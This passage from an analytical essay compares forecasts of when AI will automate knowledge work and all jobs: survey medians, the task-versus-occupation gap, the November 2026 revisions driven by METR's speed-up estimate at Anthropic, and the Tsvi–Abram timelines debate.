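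Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, expects a longer wait. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Median date | Physical or sensory ability needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company prefers to the best human ones | 2027 | No |
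| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No |
| Metaculus, easier question (about 1,800 people) | July 2026 | Turing test, exams and a video game | August 2028 | Sight, for the game |
| Kurzweil | Since 1999 | By his present definition, matching an expert in every field | 2029 | Unclear, since some experts are surgeons |
| Metaculus, harder question (about 1,900 people) | July 2026 | Longer Turing test, exams, programming and a model car | October 2032 | Yes |
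| Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* | Undated | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | No |
| AI Impacts (1,580 researchers) | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
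| AI Impacts (same survey) | December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 | Yes |

### How much the definitions explain

Metaculus forecasters expect the robot and the other extra requirements to add about four years. That is a small gap if robots need decades of further work, although the robot only has to assemble a model car, which is much easier than working in any kitchen it is placed in.

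The AI Futures Project, Alexander and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts all forecast when AI will be able to do desk work, and their dates range from about 2028 to 2050. Their different definitions don't explain the gap, because the institute's experts gave a later date for an easier event than Lifland and his colleagues did. The institute's experts were forecasting AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional, while Lifland and his colleagues were forecasting AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The institute's date is also eight years later than AI Impacts' date for AI that can do every task, including physical ones.

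The forecasts' different conditions probably explain a few years of the gap. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, whereas the institute's panel had to allow for regulation, the limit on cost and the time people take to agree that AGI has arrived. The difficulty of robotics can't explain the remaining gap of well over a decade, because the institute's definition excludes physical work. Its experts must think that desk work is harder to automate than the AI Futures Project does, or that progress will slow.

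### Every task and every occupation

The largest gap in the table is between two questions in one survey. The researchers' date for machines doing all occupations is 56 years later than their date for machines doing all tasks. It should be no later, because a job consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can do every job.

AI Impacts found a similar gap between the two questions in its 2023 survey, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told people to consider feasibility, not adoption, and the paper on it, by Katja Grace, Korzekwa and others, describes occupations becoming "fully automatable". AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap is so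 large.

A likely reason is that the two words bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, such as translating a letter, while "occupation" suggests a job like nursing, which includes lifting patients, noticing when one looks unwell and calming relatives. In the 2016 questionnaire, people also had to estimate when several particular jobs would be automated, and name one likely to be among the last, before they reached the question about all jobs. If this explanation is right, the later date may better reflect what researchers think about skills learned from the senses. It could also just be that people have no settled view and their answers depend on what the wording brings to mind.

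In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of its panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. It first reported the answers as if they were probabilities. But someone who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose it, or may be certain of progress that will split the panel 30 to 70. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

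### The November revisions

In November 2026, several forecasters brought their dates forward by years because of one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says four researchers from METR, the group that measures time horizons, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

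METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then extended the trend in several ways, and most of the results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028.

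In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe one method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, work out how fast the remainder doubles and extend the curve. They prefer this to using METR's time horizons because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

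A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on METR's estimate. One version of the November model assumes that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.2 in May. If the multiplier was 1.7 by November, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5 in six months. If it grew by the same factor in each of the next two half-years, progress in November 2027 would be almost ten times as fast as the historical rate. But if METR's low figure of 1.3 is right, the multiplier in November was still only about 1.2, so there is almost no growth to extend. With METR's high figure of 3, the same calculation gives about 70 times the historical rate.

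Outsiders can't check which is closest, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The different ways of extending the trend agree partly because most of them use information from Anthropic. The speed-up is in scores on well-specified tests, and progress towards a world model is much harder to score.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting after ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, thinks some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones also quotes her calling for much more and better evidence.

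### Accuracy on recent questions

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but some of the same people have also made shorter-term predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

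AI has improved faster on software tasks than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. When the institute's spring 2026 survey opened, the best AI system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. About 85% of the expected gain had arrived in under three weeks. Earlier in 2026, the institute had written in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

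The AI Futures Project has had to correct its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date for the full automation of programming three to five years later, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research beforehand. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the group found that the speed-up it had marked down the previous December was higher than it had expected. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027.

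These errors are a reason to move the 2050 median somewhat earlier. But doing longer programming tasks may only require more of what AI companies already do, so an expert who was too cautious about those tasks could still be right about how long it will take to find a missing idea.

### Reasons for years, a decade or decades

Rodney Brooks's predictions for robots extend to 2048 and beyond. He bases his doubts about their dexterity largely on touch, which video doesn't record. LeCun agrees that today's systems can't learn as babies do, but he still expects the wait to be years.

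Andrej Karpathy said "a decade" in his October 2025 interview with Patel. He thought AI systems still lacked continual learning, were not good enough with images and sound, and couldn't use a computer reliably. He considered these problems solvable but difficult, and said he got the number by averaging his impressions from about 15 years in the field. He doesn't think machines need to start with no built-in knowledge. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, before it has had time to learn how, and Karpathy regards training on internet text as a crude substitute for the evolution that prepared it.

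Ilya Sutskever told Patel that a machine that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. This is the most relevant of the personal forecasts, because he was estimating when the missing method itself would arrive. One of Alexander's reasons for a later date is that notes may not make up for a model's inability to keep learning. His main reason for an earlier date is that AI might speed up its own research.

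Where people work also seems to affect their answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Company staff see new models first and use them more, but they also chose to work there and may profit if AI succeeds.

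### Tsvi and Abram

People who disagree about AGI timelines rarely answer each other in detail, but two AI safety researchers, Tsvi and Abram, did so in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). By Tsvi's account, Abram gave about a 50% chance that a general AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2029. Tsvi wanted to know how anyone could be so confident.

Tsvi argues that a powerful mind depends on many ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found them through an enormous search, by testing how well each kind of brain developed from sense data and movement. AI researchers have found few. Tsvi treats models' need for large amounts of data and their poor performance on truly new problems as signs that the rest are missing. For example, he thinks children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and attach the word afterwards, whereas a language model doesn't form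 its concepts this way. He thinks AGI needs the ability to come up with ideas independently.

Abram first argued that models' writing had gone from elementary-school level in 2018 to graduate level in 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at human level. Tsvi answered that models learn from human writing, which makes human level a natural place to stop, and Abram conceded the point.

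Abram's better argument was that AI companies change their methods when the old ones run into limits. A model that only imitates text can do no better than the people who wrote the text. Training on people's ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on answers that a computer can check raises it further. Companies had made both changes in the previous few years, and Abram expected more such changes. He also cited the BabyLM competition as evidence that models don't inherently need so much data, and added that larger models usually learn more from the same data.

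BabyLM is weaker evidence than Abram needs, because its networks learned language from text, which doesn't show that a machine could form the concept of a chair before it had the word. Networks trained on children's recordings linked words to objects well only when their vision systems had already been trained on internet pictures. But Tsvi's point that models failed at new proofs, which Abram had accepted, is also much weaker after the mathematical results of 2026.

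A listener, Mateusz, compared the debate to whack-a-mole, because Abram could suggest a fix for each weakness Tsvi named, but there would always be another. Abram replied that researchers can fail as often as they like and try again. He added that they don't have to fix every weakness themselves, because AI only has to become good enough at research to take over the work.

Tsvi and Abram agree about what the models of the time couldn't do, but disagree about whether past progress is evidence that the missing ideas will come soon. Abram expects companies to keep finding new methods when they need them, as they have before. Tsvi asks what justifies extending that record from familiar tasks to creating new concepts. The answer depends on how many ideas are missing and how different they are from the last two, and neither of them knows. Abram admits that his median estimate for AGI is decades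 away after talking to Tsvi and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo.

### What a median can show

A median forecast is the middle answer, and few experts may believe it. Suppose 45 experts think current methods will produce AGI in 2030, 45 think it needs a new idea that will arrive in 2080, and ten say 2050. The median is 2050. If six of the experts who said 2080 switch to 2030, the median falls to 2030, even though the other 94 haven't changed their forecasts.

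*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between its experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. Two people would produce this split if one centred their forecast on 2035 and the other on 2065, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. Surveying more people gives a more reliable average of their opinions, but it doesn't make any of them less uncertain or remove a mistake that most of them share.

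Experts have not solved the problem of learning from the senses, so they can't work out a date by listing the remaining steps. Their median forecast is still a useful summary of informed opinion, and changes in it show when events have surprised them. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for a machine that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. All three revisions moved the date earlier, which may mean that researchers adjust too slowly. But three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence.

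Researchers can also believe that an idea is missing without expecting a long wait. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in early October 2026. In the poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said it already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 19 respondents, nearly a fifth, must therefore have given both answers. The poll was small and may not be representative.
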